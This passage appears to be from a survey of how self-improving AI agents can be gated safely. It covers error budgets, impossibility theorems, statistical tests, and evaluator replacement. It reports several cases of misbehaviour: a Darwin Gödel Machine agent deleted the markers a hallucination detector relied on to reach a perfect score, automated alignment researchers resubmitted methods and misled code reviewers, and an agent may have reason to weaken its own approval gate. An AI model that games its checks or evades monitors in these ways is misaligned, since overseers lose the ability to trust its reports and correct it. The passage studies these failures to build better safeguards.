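| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
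| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26% | over 99% |

The total risk therefore depends heavily on whether an agent will need only tens of changes, as Christiano argues, or thousands. If each approval has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error over 30 changes is about 3%. Keeping the risk that low over 1,000 changes would require an error rate of about 0.003% per approval.

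The chance of a false approval also depends on how many bad candidates reach the gate. Suppose a search submits 3,000 candidates, 1,000 of them bad, and the gate has a 0.1% chance of accepting each bad one. The chance of at least one false approval is again 63%, even if the gate approves only 30 candidates.

A frozen evaluator's errors are probably not independent, because it repeats its mistakes on similar candidates. In an extreme case, the evaluator has a 0.1% chance of having a flaw that makes every approval wrong, and otherwise it makes no errors. The chance of at least one error then stays at 0.1% however many successors it approves, but if the flaw exists, all of them are bad. Whether or not the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is never more than the sum of their individual chances.

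### Bounded risk and unbounded improvement

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep its total risk bounded over an endless series of proposals and still go on accepting improvements. At step n, the gate accepts an unsafe proposal with probability δₙ and a safe one with probability TPRₙ (the true positive rate). The two requirements are

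*Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞*

If the false acceptance rates δₙ have a finite sum, there is a positive chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change. Any constant δ, however small, has an infinite sum, so the gate must keep getting stricter. For example, δₙ = 0.01/n² adds up to about 0.016 over all steps. If the true positive rates TPRₙ have an infinite sum, the gate also never stops accepting safe changes.

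Strictness costs improvements, because the gate sees only some features of each proposal, and safe and unsafe proposals can have the same features. Scrivens uses a standard inequality for this trade-off:

*TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β, with β between 0 and 1*

The proof uses the ratio of how common a given set of features is among safe proposals to how common it is among unsafe ones. TPRₙ is the sum of this ratio over everything the gate accepts, weighted by how common those features are among unsafe proposals. Hölder's inequality bounds this sum by Cδₙ^β, where the constant C depends on how large the ratio gets. If δₙ shrinks like 1/nᵖ with p > 1, TPRₙ is at most a constant times 1/n^(pβ). As long as the ratio is not extreme too often, β can be close enough to 1 to make pβ > 1. The sum of TPRₙ is then finite, so the gate meets the requirement that the sum of δₙ be finite but fails the requirement that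 the sum of TPRₙ be infinite.

Suppose an evaluator's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for unsafe proposals and 1 for safe ones. This evaluator ranks a random safe proposal above a random unsafe one 76% of the time. The best possible gate accepts every score above a threshold, which gives TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + 1), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under the schedule 0.01/n², even if every proposal were safe, this gate would accept an average of about 0.25 proposals over an unlimited sequence.

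For a limited number of steps N and a total budget B for the δₙ, the most that a gate can accept is

*U(N, B) = N × TPR(B/N)*

The best policy is to spend the budget evenly. With B = 1, the formula gives:

| Proposals | False acceptance rate allowed at each step | Most safe proposals the gate can accept |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 32.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 87.2 |

So a million steps yield about 87 accepted changes, whereas a gate that never erred and recognized half of the safe proposals would accept 500,000. Some of the accepted changes may be useless, since the theorem only distinguishes safe changes from unsafe ones.

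### Eighteen classifiers and a verifier

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens tested gates on a neural network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. Each proposal added random noise to the parameters, and about 19% of such changes to a safe controller left it safe. Three gates designed for the task ran for 500 steps:

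| Gate | Unsafe proposals accepted | Safe proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained once | 37% | 42% |
| Same network, retrained every 50 steps | 2% | 1% |
| Gate that adapts its estimate of where safety ends | 9% | 5% |

The retrained network rejected everything after step 42. Fifteen other classifiers also failed the two requirements, including a deep network that had labelled all its training examples correctly.

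This is weaker evidence than fifteen classifiers would normally provide. They kept a roughly constant error rate, which fails the first requirement by definition, even at one in a billion. The safe and unsafe proposals were also hard to tell apart. In three standard robot simulations, Scrivens measured a gap between them of only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a gap that small means ranking a random safe and unsafe pair correctly 52% or 53% of the time. A gate that inaccurate will do badly over 500 steps regardless of any theorem.

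The alternative in these experiments is a verifier that accepts only small changes. Suppose the current controller stays at least a distance m from every obstacle in a fixed set of test runs, and that changing its parameters by one unit shifts its path by at most L (a *Lipschitz constant*). Then any controller whose parameters differ from the current ones by less than r = m/L also avoids the obstacles in those runs. With m = 0.326 and L = 44.57, r is 0.0073. The verifier accepted all 500 proposals, and all were safe.

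But those proposals were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers judged. For proposals as large as the classifiers', the verifier would have accepted fewer than one in a million. L was also an estimate, with a safety factor of 2.5. Provable values of L were available for networks of up to 17,408 parameters, and for the largest of these the provable radius was several hundred times smaller than the estimated one.

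To approve controllers beyond the current ball, the gate can retest a controller near the ball's edge and draw a new ball around that controller. On a simulated robot arm with obstacles, the safety margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten successive balls in a representative run. In one of five repetitions, the gate accepted 6 unsafe controllers in 400 checks, so its estimates of L were not all true upper bounds.

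Scrivens also applied the method to fine-tuning a 7.6-billion-parameter language model. The balls covered 158 of 200 training steps, and at the other 42 the model passed a safety test with ten prompts. On a stricter test with 50 prompts, it failed 20 of 49 checks, and the final model was not safe by that test. The balls again relied on estimates. A formula that Scrivens derived would certify only about two training steps for a model of this size. Such a verifier can approve a near-copy of the current agent, but a successor worth building will usually differ from it much more.

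### How far the ceiling depends on its assumptions

The figure of 87 looks very different once the rarity of unsafe proposals comes in. δ is the chance of accepting a proposal *given that it is unsafe*. A budget of 1 therefore means one expected false approval if all million proposals are unsafe, while the figure of 87 assumes that all million are safe. Suppose instead that a known share is unsafe and that designers tolerate one expected false approval in the whole run. The same evaluator then gives:

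| Share of proposals that are unsafe | False acceptance rate allowed | Safe proposals accepted in a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0002% | 76 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 3,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 18,300 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 92,400 |

Over an infinite run, the rarity of bad successors doesn't make the gate safe, because a constant share only multiplies the total risk by a constant. Over a run of practical length, that share can change the total risk by a factor of a thousand, but designers rarely know what it is.

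The ceiling also assumes that the gate gets one score per proposal. If it can run k independent tests of the same quality, the gap between safe and unsafe proposals grows to √k standard deviations. With 23 tests per proposal, a gate held to the same false acceptance rate of one in a million would accept 52% of safe proposals, or about 517,000 per million instead of 87. The tests' errors must be independent, so scoring a candidate 23 times with the same frozen evaluator adds nothing. The theorem is therefore a fair model of a gate that relies on a single learned score, but not of one that can run the candidate repeatedly.

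The theorem also assumes overlap, meaning that an unsafe proposal could have any features a safe one could. The verifier's ball breaks this assumption, because every controller inside it is safe. A classifier that measured distance from the current controller could learn to accept exactly the proposals the verifier accepts. The result seems to depend on whether the gate's inputs can ever rule out harm, though Scrivens presents it as a divide between classifying and verifying. The theorem covers only continuous parameters, while self-improving coding agents edit prompts and code, which are discrete.

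The main theorems assume stationarity, meaning that the distributions of safe and unsafe proposals never change. An extension allows the distributions to change, provided they never become too easy to tell apart and the allowed risk shrinks fast enough. Scrivens says the finite ceiling does not require stationarity, but its formula uses the same gap at every step, so the ceiling holds only if the gap never exceeds that value.

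The impossibility does not hold for some schedules. Scrivens acknowledges that the sequence 1/(n ln² n) has a finite sum but shrinks so slowly that the best gate can satisfy both requirements. The number of accepted proposals still grows very slowly, because the finite ceiling applies to every schedule. Scrivens also exempts runs of about 100 steps or fewer with a generous budget, so the theorem matters little if Christiano is right that tens of changes are enough and the search for them is short.

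Also, no one is likely to need infinitely many improvements. Wang, Dorchen and Jin point out that if every accepted edit must lower an agent's error rate by at least τ, the number of edits cannot exceed the total possible reduction divided by τ. If an agent starts with an error rate of 30%, can reach 10% at best, and must improve by at least one percentage point each time, it will accept at most 20 edits, though it may consider any number of candidates.

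### Spending an error budget

When candidates can run repeatedly, designers can decide in advance how much risk to allow across the whole series. In *SGM*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) do this with a *Statistical Gödel Machine*, which keeps the Gödel machine's loop but requires statistical evidence instead of a proof. The designers limit the total chance of ever accepting a harmful change to, for example, 10%, and divide that among the rounds in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With six rounds, the shares are 4.1%, 2.0%, 1.4%, 1.0%, 0.8% and 0.7%.

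In each round, the machine trains the current version and the proposed one from the same random seeds and compares them seed by seed. In the simplest version of the test, it accepts the proposal if

*average gain − w√(ln(1/δₜ)/(2n)) > 0*

Here n is the number of seeds, w is the width of the range in which the differences can fall, and δₜ is the round's share of the budget. The number of seeds needed to confirm a given gain grows in proportion to ln(1/δₜ), which is 2.3 for a share of 10% and 9.2 for a share of 0.01%. Spreading a 10% budget evenly over 1,000 rounds therefore takes four times as many seeds per candidate as using it all in one round. That is a modest requirement given the 63% in the opening table.

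Wu and colleagues screen each candidate in a short trial and retest only the promising ones with more seeds and longer training. On CIFAR-100, an image-classification benchmark, their gate accepted one of ten proposals, which raised accuracy from 56.05% to 61.56% over 30 seeds. On ImageNet-100, one proposal scored 2.9 points higher in screening, so a system that kept whatever did best in a short trial would have adopted it. The gate rejected it because it scored 4 points lower in the retest.

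They also propose using the risk budget only when a candidate reaches confirmation. In a test with an artificial gain of 4 points, this version accepted the first candidate that reached confirmation, with 4.1% of risk available. Under the ordinary schedule, no candidate reached confirmation until the third round, when the share of risk available had fallen to 1.4%, and none was accepted. Candidates reached confirmation in different rounds under the two versions, so this single comparison is only an illustration.

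As described, the paper's default method can accept a harmful candidate because of evidence from an earlier one. It multiplies the evidence from all rounds into one running total and accepts a candidate when the total reaches 10 (for a 10% budget). Suppose a good candidate raises the total to 50 and the next candidate, which is slightly harmful, halves it to 25. The total is still above 10, so the gate accepts the harmful candidate. Starting each candidate with a fresh total and its own share of the budget would fix this.

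### Gains that accumulate

Cai and colleagues do similar accounting for gains. Their two-gate rule for scaffold changes requires a minimum gain on failed tasks and limits how much performance can change on the rest, so each accepted change guarantees a gain.

If an agent fails 30% of its tasks, the rule might require gains on those tasks worth at least 10 points of the overall score and allow an average change of at most 5 points on the other 70%. In the worst case, all of that change is a loss, so the guaranteed gain is 10 − 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 points. If each measurement can be off by 2 points and the failure rate by 1 percentage point, the guaranteed gain falls to 10 − 2 − 0.71 × 7, or about 3 points.

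If the chance that the measurements miss by more than their margins is β at each step, then with probability at least 1 − Σβ the final agent is better than the first by at least the sum of the guaranteed gains. For five adoptions like the one above, that sum is 15 points. The bound holds however the steps depend on one another. But Σβ includes every step, even those where the gate rejected the candidate, so at β = 0.1% the guaranteed probability falls to zero after 1,000 attempts. If the users' tasks change along the way, the guaranteed total gain falls as the changes accumulate.

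Fresh reference data are necessary after each adoption because the old records show which tasks the previous agent failed, and the new agent fails on different ones. The gate has also used those records to choose the new agent, so they will tend to make it look better than it is.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin allow a gate to reuse one validation set for any number of edits. Their margin for error covers every predictor the agent is allowed to reach, so it holds whichever one the search picks. The designers must fix that set of predictors and the gate's thresholds before looking at the data. Covering every predictor makes the margin wide, roughly √((K + ln(1/δ))/n) for n validation cases, where K measures the complexity of the set of predictors and δ here is the chance that the margin fails. With K = 50 and δ = 1%, ignoring constants, the margin is about 7 points for 10,000 cases, and a candidate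 has to beat the current agent by twice the margin plus the minimum gain. A million cases bring the margin down to 0.7 points. For most agents, collecting fresh data will be easier than collecting a validation set that large.

Cai and colleagues also calculate how much testing is enough to confirm gains above the two-gate rule's ceiling. In the cases they analyse, the required numbers of failed tasks, reference records and repetitions per task each grow roughly as 1/u², where u is the distance from a perfect score. Halving u therefore multiplies the total number of runs by about 16. They prove that, in the worst case, every procedure needs more testing as u shrinks, though their lower bound grows only as 1/u.

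Caution made the gate miss at least one likely improvement in their experiment on DS-1000, a collection of data-science programming problems. A language model produced 288 modifications of a problem-solving scaffold, and the gate, using 48 validation tasks, passed two. In a later audit with repeated runs, about a third of the modifications appeared to meet the target. Many of those were probably lucky, but for one rejected modification the extra runs supported a real gain of at least 5.6 points. Its measured gain on failed tasks in the original validation had been 14.6 points, but the lower bound on that gain was 3.8 points and the rule required 5.

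### When every accepted step makes the agent worse

All these guarantees concern the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the gate makes no error at all about that score and the agent still gets steadily worse. The agent has 2k tasks, and the gate counts a task as solved only if the agent finishes within a time limit. The true score also counts correct answers that arrive late. With k = 3, there are six tasks:

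| Version | Solved in time | Solved late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up the agent's answer to one task it solved slowly and leaves it unable to solve another. These losses occur without deceptive proposers or noisy measurements. An error budget would not help, because every accepted change improves what the gate measures. The two-gate rule's limit on losses would not help either, because the gate already counts the slow tasks as failures, so losing them does not change its measurements.

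The worst-case loss depends on the largest gap between the measured and true value of an output. Cai and colleagues prove that if the two never differ by more than ε, the true gain over the whole series is at least the measured gain minus 2ε. This limit doesn't grow with the number of updates, much as Tětek and colleagues found for an agent with a slightly wrong utility function. With ε = 0.02, a measured gain of 15 points means a true gain of at least 11. In the example with six tasks, though, a late correct answer is worth 0 by one measure and 1 by the other, so ε = 1 and the bound is uninformative. The same is true for a learned evaluator that is accurate on average but badly wrong about some kinds of behaviour.

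Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the time limit for ordinary rounds and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. In the example, a longer limit would reveal that the score had fallen from 6 to 3. Comparing the newest version with the original, as well as with its immediate predecessor, also helps. A test with a standard error of 1 point can't detect a loss of 0.2 points from a single update, but it will detect the 6-point gap between the newest version and the original after 30 such updates.

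The larger evaluation has a limit too, so the same construction works with answers that arrive just after that limit. A proposer might also learn when the larger evaluations happen. According to Moser and colleagues, it is an open question how quickly an agent can drift when the proposer adapts to the schedule.

### Keeping the evaluator or replacing it

If designers never change the evaluator, no successor can relax its standards, but each generation of candidates differs more from the examples the evaluator was trained on. Judges trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers. Retraining reward models on fresh labels narrowed the gap between their scores and the true ones. An evaluator for successors will probably need replacing too, but replacing it also changes the system, and a bad new evaluator can approve many bad successors before anyone notices.

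*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* treats the rule that selects and approves edits as one of the parts an agent might modify. The guarantee that Wang, Dorchen and Jin give for their gate depends on *gate integrity*, which requires that the gate stay fixed or that every permitted change to it preserve the same cap on complexity. Without that condition, an agent trying to raise its utility may have a reason to weaken the gate, because the gate blocks edits that seem likely to raise it.

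They suggest making the gate impossible to edit, having something outside the agent enforce it, or adding a second gate for changes to the first. A second gate would need protection too, and they say they have not solved this regress. Requiring a new evaluator to preserve the cap is also a modest standard. It keeps learning possible, but an evaluator could meet it fully and still reward the wrong things.

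An invented example shows how much depends on who approves the replacement. In it, 0.1% of a good evaluator's approvals are false, compared with 5% of a bad one's. In the last two rows, designers install a newly trained evaluator after every 100 approvals.

| Policy | Expected false approvals in 1,000 | In 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed evaluator, no change in its error rate | 1 | 10 |
| Fixed evaluator, error rate rises by 0.1 points after every 100 approvals | 5.5 | 505 |
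| Replaced evaluator, each new one has a 1% chance of being bad | 1.4 | 15 |
| Replaced evaluator, same chance, but a bad one always approves another bad one | 3.1 | 189 |

Replacing the evaluator works better than letting it go stale, even with a small chance of a bad replacement each time. The last two rows differ only because one lets each evaluator choose the next. The difference is small over 1,000 approvals but more than tenfold over 10,000, because a bad evaluator is never removed.

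Designers need evidence about a new evaluator that does not come from the old one. Agreement with the old evaluator is a poor test because it penalizes the new one for correcting the old one's mistakes. A better test is to have both score recent successors that neither saw in training and whose outcomes are known. Such successors are plentiful for agents that write code in a sandbox, but when an agent's work takes years to judge, there may be none by the time the evaluator is due to be replaced.

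Periodic larger evaluations and outside human checks catch different failures. A larger evaluation is easy to repeat and good at finding losses that build up slowly, but only in what it measures. If it doesn't count late answers, it will miss them even with ten times as many tasks and the same time limit. A person can notice that the agent has stopped attempting hard problems and change the test. The impossibility theorems of Moser and colleagues don't cover such human checks, but people also miss errors in work that is better than their own.

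People are also too slow to examine 1,000 successors closely. If the evaluator is replaced after every 100 approvals, they have only nine replacements to examine over the same period, and catching a bad one prevents about five false approvals in the next 100 alone.

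## Learned approval in automated AI research

Automated research pipelines already approve changes to code, models and training methods without asking a person each time. In most of them, the decisive score comes from running the candidate on a benchmark, much as AlphaGo Zero tested new networks by having them play games. Learned judges handle other tasks, such as reading code before it runs, reviewing papers or choosing which ideas to try. When no benchmark measures the goal, approval depends more on these judges.

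### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps Schmidhuber's idea of an agent that rewrites itself, but it asks for benchmark results instead of a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, start with one simple coding agent and repeat four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
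3. The resulting child attempts ten tasks. The system discards it if it doesn't run or can no longer edit code.
4. Otherwise the child joins the archive and attempts more tasks. On SWE-bench, the strongest children go on to 200.

A child agent does not have to outscore its parent to be kept. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a gate that required an improvement at every step would have rejected them, and the best agent would never have existed. A weak child does little harm, since the older versions stay in the archive. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest agent, the results were worse, because one poor modification held back every agent after it.

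Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, so about two-thirds of the apparent gain carried over to the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets of tasks, whereas the winner scored 7 points lower on the full benchmark. The optimizer's curse predicts such a drop because the search picked the winner for its score on those 50 tasks, but 7 points is only about one standard error.

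The improvements also carried over to a different language model. The search had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but when the agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%.

No person approves individual modifications. People chose the language models, the benchmarks and the rule for picking parents, and the agents cannot change any of these. (The Huxley-Gödel Machine later replaced the parent rule with one based on descendants' results.)

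### Defeating the measurement

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues gave the system a different goal. When its input was very long, the language model sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as plain text instead of running the command, then reported that all the tests had passed. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent ran three tasks and could score up to 2.

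One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it had removed the markers that the detector relied on from the log, against its instructions. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector could no longer catch them. A gate that accepted the highest scorer would have approved this agent over the one that partly solved the problem.

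The agents could not see the checking code while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that hiding the code made such behaviour less frequent. Hiding it could not prevent the behaviour, because the checker read logs that the candidate's own code produced. Designers can avoid this failure by putting the logging outside the code that agents may edit.

### Grading a research agent on hidden data

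AIDE², a system from Weco AI, is closer to the basic loop of proposer and gate, because each accepted rewrite replaces the current agent. The agent improves code for AI research tasks, such as training a model, and sees a score while it works. The system then grades the agent on data that the agent never sees, with a fixed budget for each task (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*). The gate accepts a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. The proposer is a research agent that Weco's engineers developed over two years. It sees the grades but cannot change the acceptance rule.

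In an eight-day run, the gate accepted seven of 99 rewrites. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-built agent. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks not used in the selection, but an earlier agent, accepted at step 47, did better than the final one on two of the four.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested for reward hacking, which here means speeding up a piece of code in isolation without speeding up the program that uses it. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, although the gate had never measured it. That is a difference of about nine of the 38 test cases per agent. The drop is encouraging, but nobody knows which rewrites caused it.

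Two features of the final agent would concern anyone who approves successors by score alone. The first is a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had one lucky score. When the researchers replayed the test runs, they found that the rule had never changed a choice, so the gate had approved a safeguard that does nothing. The second is a patch to the scoring of one task, where a single failed test case used to crash the whole evaluation. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the broken evaluation when it could have exploited it. This reflects well on the agent, but it also reveals a weakness in the gate, since a candidate was able to change how it was graded. Some of the agent's higher score may come from the repair.

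The acceptance rule is also sensitive to noise. It can accept a mediocre agent because of a lucky score, and every later candidate then has to beat that inflated score, so the rule can reject a series of real improvements. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) measured this effect in 16 runs of an evolutionary search called SkillOpt-Lite. With one validation run per candidate, an ordinary candidate sometimes scored 80% by luck, and the search stalled within four rounds. Averaging 16 validation runs per candidate raised the mean final test score from 61.4% to 64.4% and the best from 64.8% to 72.7%, but required 16 times as much validation. Wu and colleagues' statistical gate retests the current agent whenever a challenger appears, so an earlier lucky score doesn't count.

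### How much the final choice costs

A research agent faces a similar decision when it has built many models for a task and must submit one. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a poor choice hurts performance on MLE-bench, a set of past Kaggle competitions in which agents try to win medals. The agent uses a validation score to guide its search, but medals depend on separate test data. For one agent, AIDE, the medal rate implied by validation scores kept rising over 24 hours, while the real rate levelled off and then dipped slightly.

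The researchers then let the agents use the true test scores, which no real competitor could see. In one version, the agents used them throughout. In another, they searched by validation score as usual and used the test scores only to pick the final submission.

| Agent's search method | Gain in medal rate from using test scores throughout | Share of that gain from the final choice alone |
|---|---|---|
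| Tree search | 9.4 points | all |
| Evolutionary search | 12.4 points | all |
| Always improve the best so far (Toledo's version) | 15 points | over 60% |
| Always improve the best so far (AIDE) | 16.6 points | over 60% |

Choosing the final submission by test score added 9 to 13 points, a large gain given that the best agent won medals in 47.7% of attempts. These gains are upper limits on what a better selection rule could achieve, because choosing by test score also benefits from luck in the test data.

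The noisy validation score did less damage during the search than in the final choice, at least for the two methods that explore several lines of work at once, because a wrong turn in one line leaves the others intact. When the agents could submit their top three candidates by validation score and count the best result, they gained about 10 points, so even a noisy score can produce a useful shortlist.

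*AIRA_2* (2026) gives two causes for the gap between validation and test results. Agents game the scores they report themselves, and they use the same validation data for the search and the final choice. Errors in running the code add noise. By contrast, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why the gap between measured and true performance stays small in ordinary machine learning research, even when an agent consults the same validation data repeatedly. Both papers can be right, because a validation score can be within a point of true performance and still lead to the wrong choice among 50 candidates that differ by less than a point, and in a competition a small difference can decide a medal.

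### Learned reviewers of papers and code

Moser and colleagues list automated reviewers among the gates that current pipelines use. Their main example is the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI and academic collaborators introduced in 2024. The system generates research ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. Its reviewer is a language model that reads a finished paper, fills in a conference review form and recommends acceptance or rejection. The system can use those reviews when it generates its next ideas.

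The AI Scientist's designers tested its automated reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. It accepted 61% of the papers the conference had accepted and 31% of those it had rejected. The corresponding figures for human reviewers, from an experiment at another conference, were 48% and 17%. If accepted and rejected papers count equally, the model and the human reviewers are about equally accurate (65% and 66%). But most papers are not good enough to accept, so the model's higher rate of accepting weak papers matters more. If one paper in ten deserves acceptance, 82% of the model's approvals are wrong, compared with 76% for people. The test also used papers by human researchers, whereas the AI Scientist's reviewer has to judge papers that a similar model wrote.

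This reviewer is a learned evaluator in most respects, but a bad paper that it approves does not become the next reviewer.

A learned reviewer can also check for cheating while a benchmark measures success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Anthropic researchers used both for "automated alignment researchers", agents that look for training methods to make other models behave better. A language model read the code of each proposed method before it ran and rejected code that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. Another monitor rejected code that differed materially from the agent's written description. Each approval applied only to the exact code reviewed, so any edit required a new approval.

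After the runs, another monitor searched all 1,601 attempts for cheating and confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from noise. In ten, it had built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step (some cases involved more than one of these). Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three in its group. However, the proposer, the code monitor and the model that confirmed the cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8, so if the proposer classifies a trick as legitimate, the other two may well do the same.

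Some systems leave the final decision to a person. Cai and colleagues mention MOSS, which lets agents in everyday use rewrite their own source code. It tests each change on tasks where the agent has failed, installs it only with the user's approval, and restores the old version if the new one fails its health checks.

| System | Who proposes | What scores the candidate | What stays fixed | Who has the last word |
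|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Any agent in the archive | Coding benchmark | Language models, benchmark, rule for picking parents | An automatic rule |
| AIDE² | A human-built research agent | Average result on hidden data | Language models, budgets, acceptance rule | An automatic rule |
| AI Scientist | A language model | A learned reviewer | The reviewer | People, if the paper is to be published |
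| Automated alignment researchers | Five agents that share results | Benchmarks, after learned monitors approve the code | Benchmarks, rules, training budget | The researchers, using a hidden benchmark |
| MOSS | The agent in use | Tests on past failures | The language model | The user |

None of these systems selects the next agent using a learned prediction alone. Any successor that takes over automatically has first run on real tasks.

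### What automated alignment researchers achieved

Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes per attempt and shared their results on a forum.

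The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, where 0 means no change and 1 a perfect result. Using the geometric mean is a simple protection against overoptimization, because a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, even though its ordinary average is 60%. The gate disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, whatever their score.

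On all ten failures, the leading method also improved the result on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Optimizing for a single benchmark did not produce improvements that generalized.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had at most eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The result is good evidence that agents can find effective methods when a quick and trustworthy score is available, but it does little to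 show that they have better ideas than the researchers.

### Judging research before anyone runs it

A few weeks after that result, another group at Anthropic reported on a task without such a score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. To get reliable labels, they had the researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only judgements that the researchers felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for an experienced researcher.

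Fable 5's 60% is 55 correct answers out of 92 pairs, while guessing would average 46 with a standard deviation of about 5. Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance, and Baig and colleagues could not distinguish the other models from guessing. A model that only guessed would score at least 55 about 4% of the time, so with several models tested, one such score could be luck.

One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. This is a fair point about the size of the gap, since a model that could search the literature and run a small pilot experiment might do considerably better, and so might the people. The labels also record what experts prefer, and nobody knows how many of the preferred projects would have succeeded. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger collection of 1,099 proposals reconstructed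 from ICLR submissions, has the same limitation because its labels are the reviewers' ratings.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with what people in the same fields published in 2026. Six models wrote the proposals after reading the literature up to 2025. They took up similar tasks and methods to the human researchers but rarely proposed the specific approaches that people pursued. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so those ideas were probably weak rather than overlooked opportunities.

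A learned evaluator that gives too much weight to presentation will overrate AI-written proposals in particular. People make similar mistakes. Srikanth and colleagues cite studies in which reviewers rated language models' ideas as more novel than those of human experts, but the advantage shrank after people carried out the ideas.

Language models can also favour their own writing when they act as judges. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) trained models to recognize their own summaries and found that the better a model became at this, the more strongly it preferred them. If the same model proposes successors and judges them, this bias would lead it to wrongly approve some of its own candidates and miss improvements among those that people wrote.

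### Why success on benchmarks does not carry over

Agents can beat experienced researchers at improving a score and still be poor judges of proposals, because searching with a reliable test requires little judgement. If only 2% of an agent's ideas are good, but it can try 150 of them and a test identifies the good ones, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If nobody can run the ideas, and a judge accepts 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, 3% of the accepted ideas are good, barely more than the original 2%.

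Averaging many opinions would help if the judges made independent mistakes. If 15 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time. Asking one model 15 times improves accuracy much less, since it tends to make the same mistake each time.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why judgement is particularly hard to automate in alignment research. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can verify success, from "fuzzy" ones without clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed, and an agent that learns from human ratings will learn the flaws too.

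Deciding whether the next model is safe to use involves several tasks of this difficult kind. Researchers cannot give the model a chance to cause a disaster and watch what happens, so they test its honesty in artificial situations or examine its internal activity, then judge how well the results predict its behaviour in the real world. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that the agents have nothing to improve when a failure has no benchmark.

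Combining the evidence is also hard, even when each piece is sound. Suppose designers think a successor has a 10% chance of being misaligned. They run five tests, each of which misses a misaligned model 20% of the time and never flags an aligned one, and the successor passes all five.

| How the tests' errors are related | Chance that a misaligned model passes all five | Remaining chance that the successor is misaligned |
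|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.03% | 0.004% |
| A 10% chance that one shared flaw makes all five miss | 10% | 1.1% |

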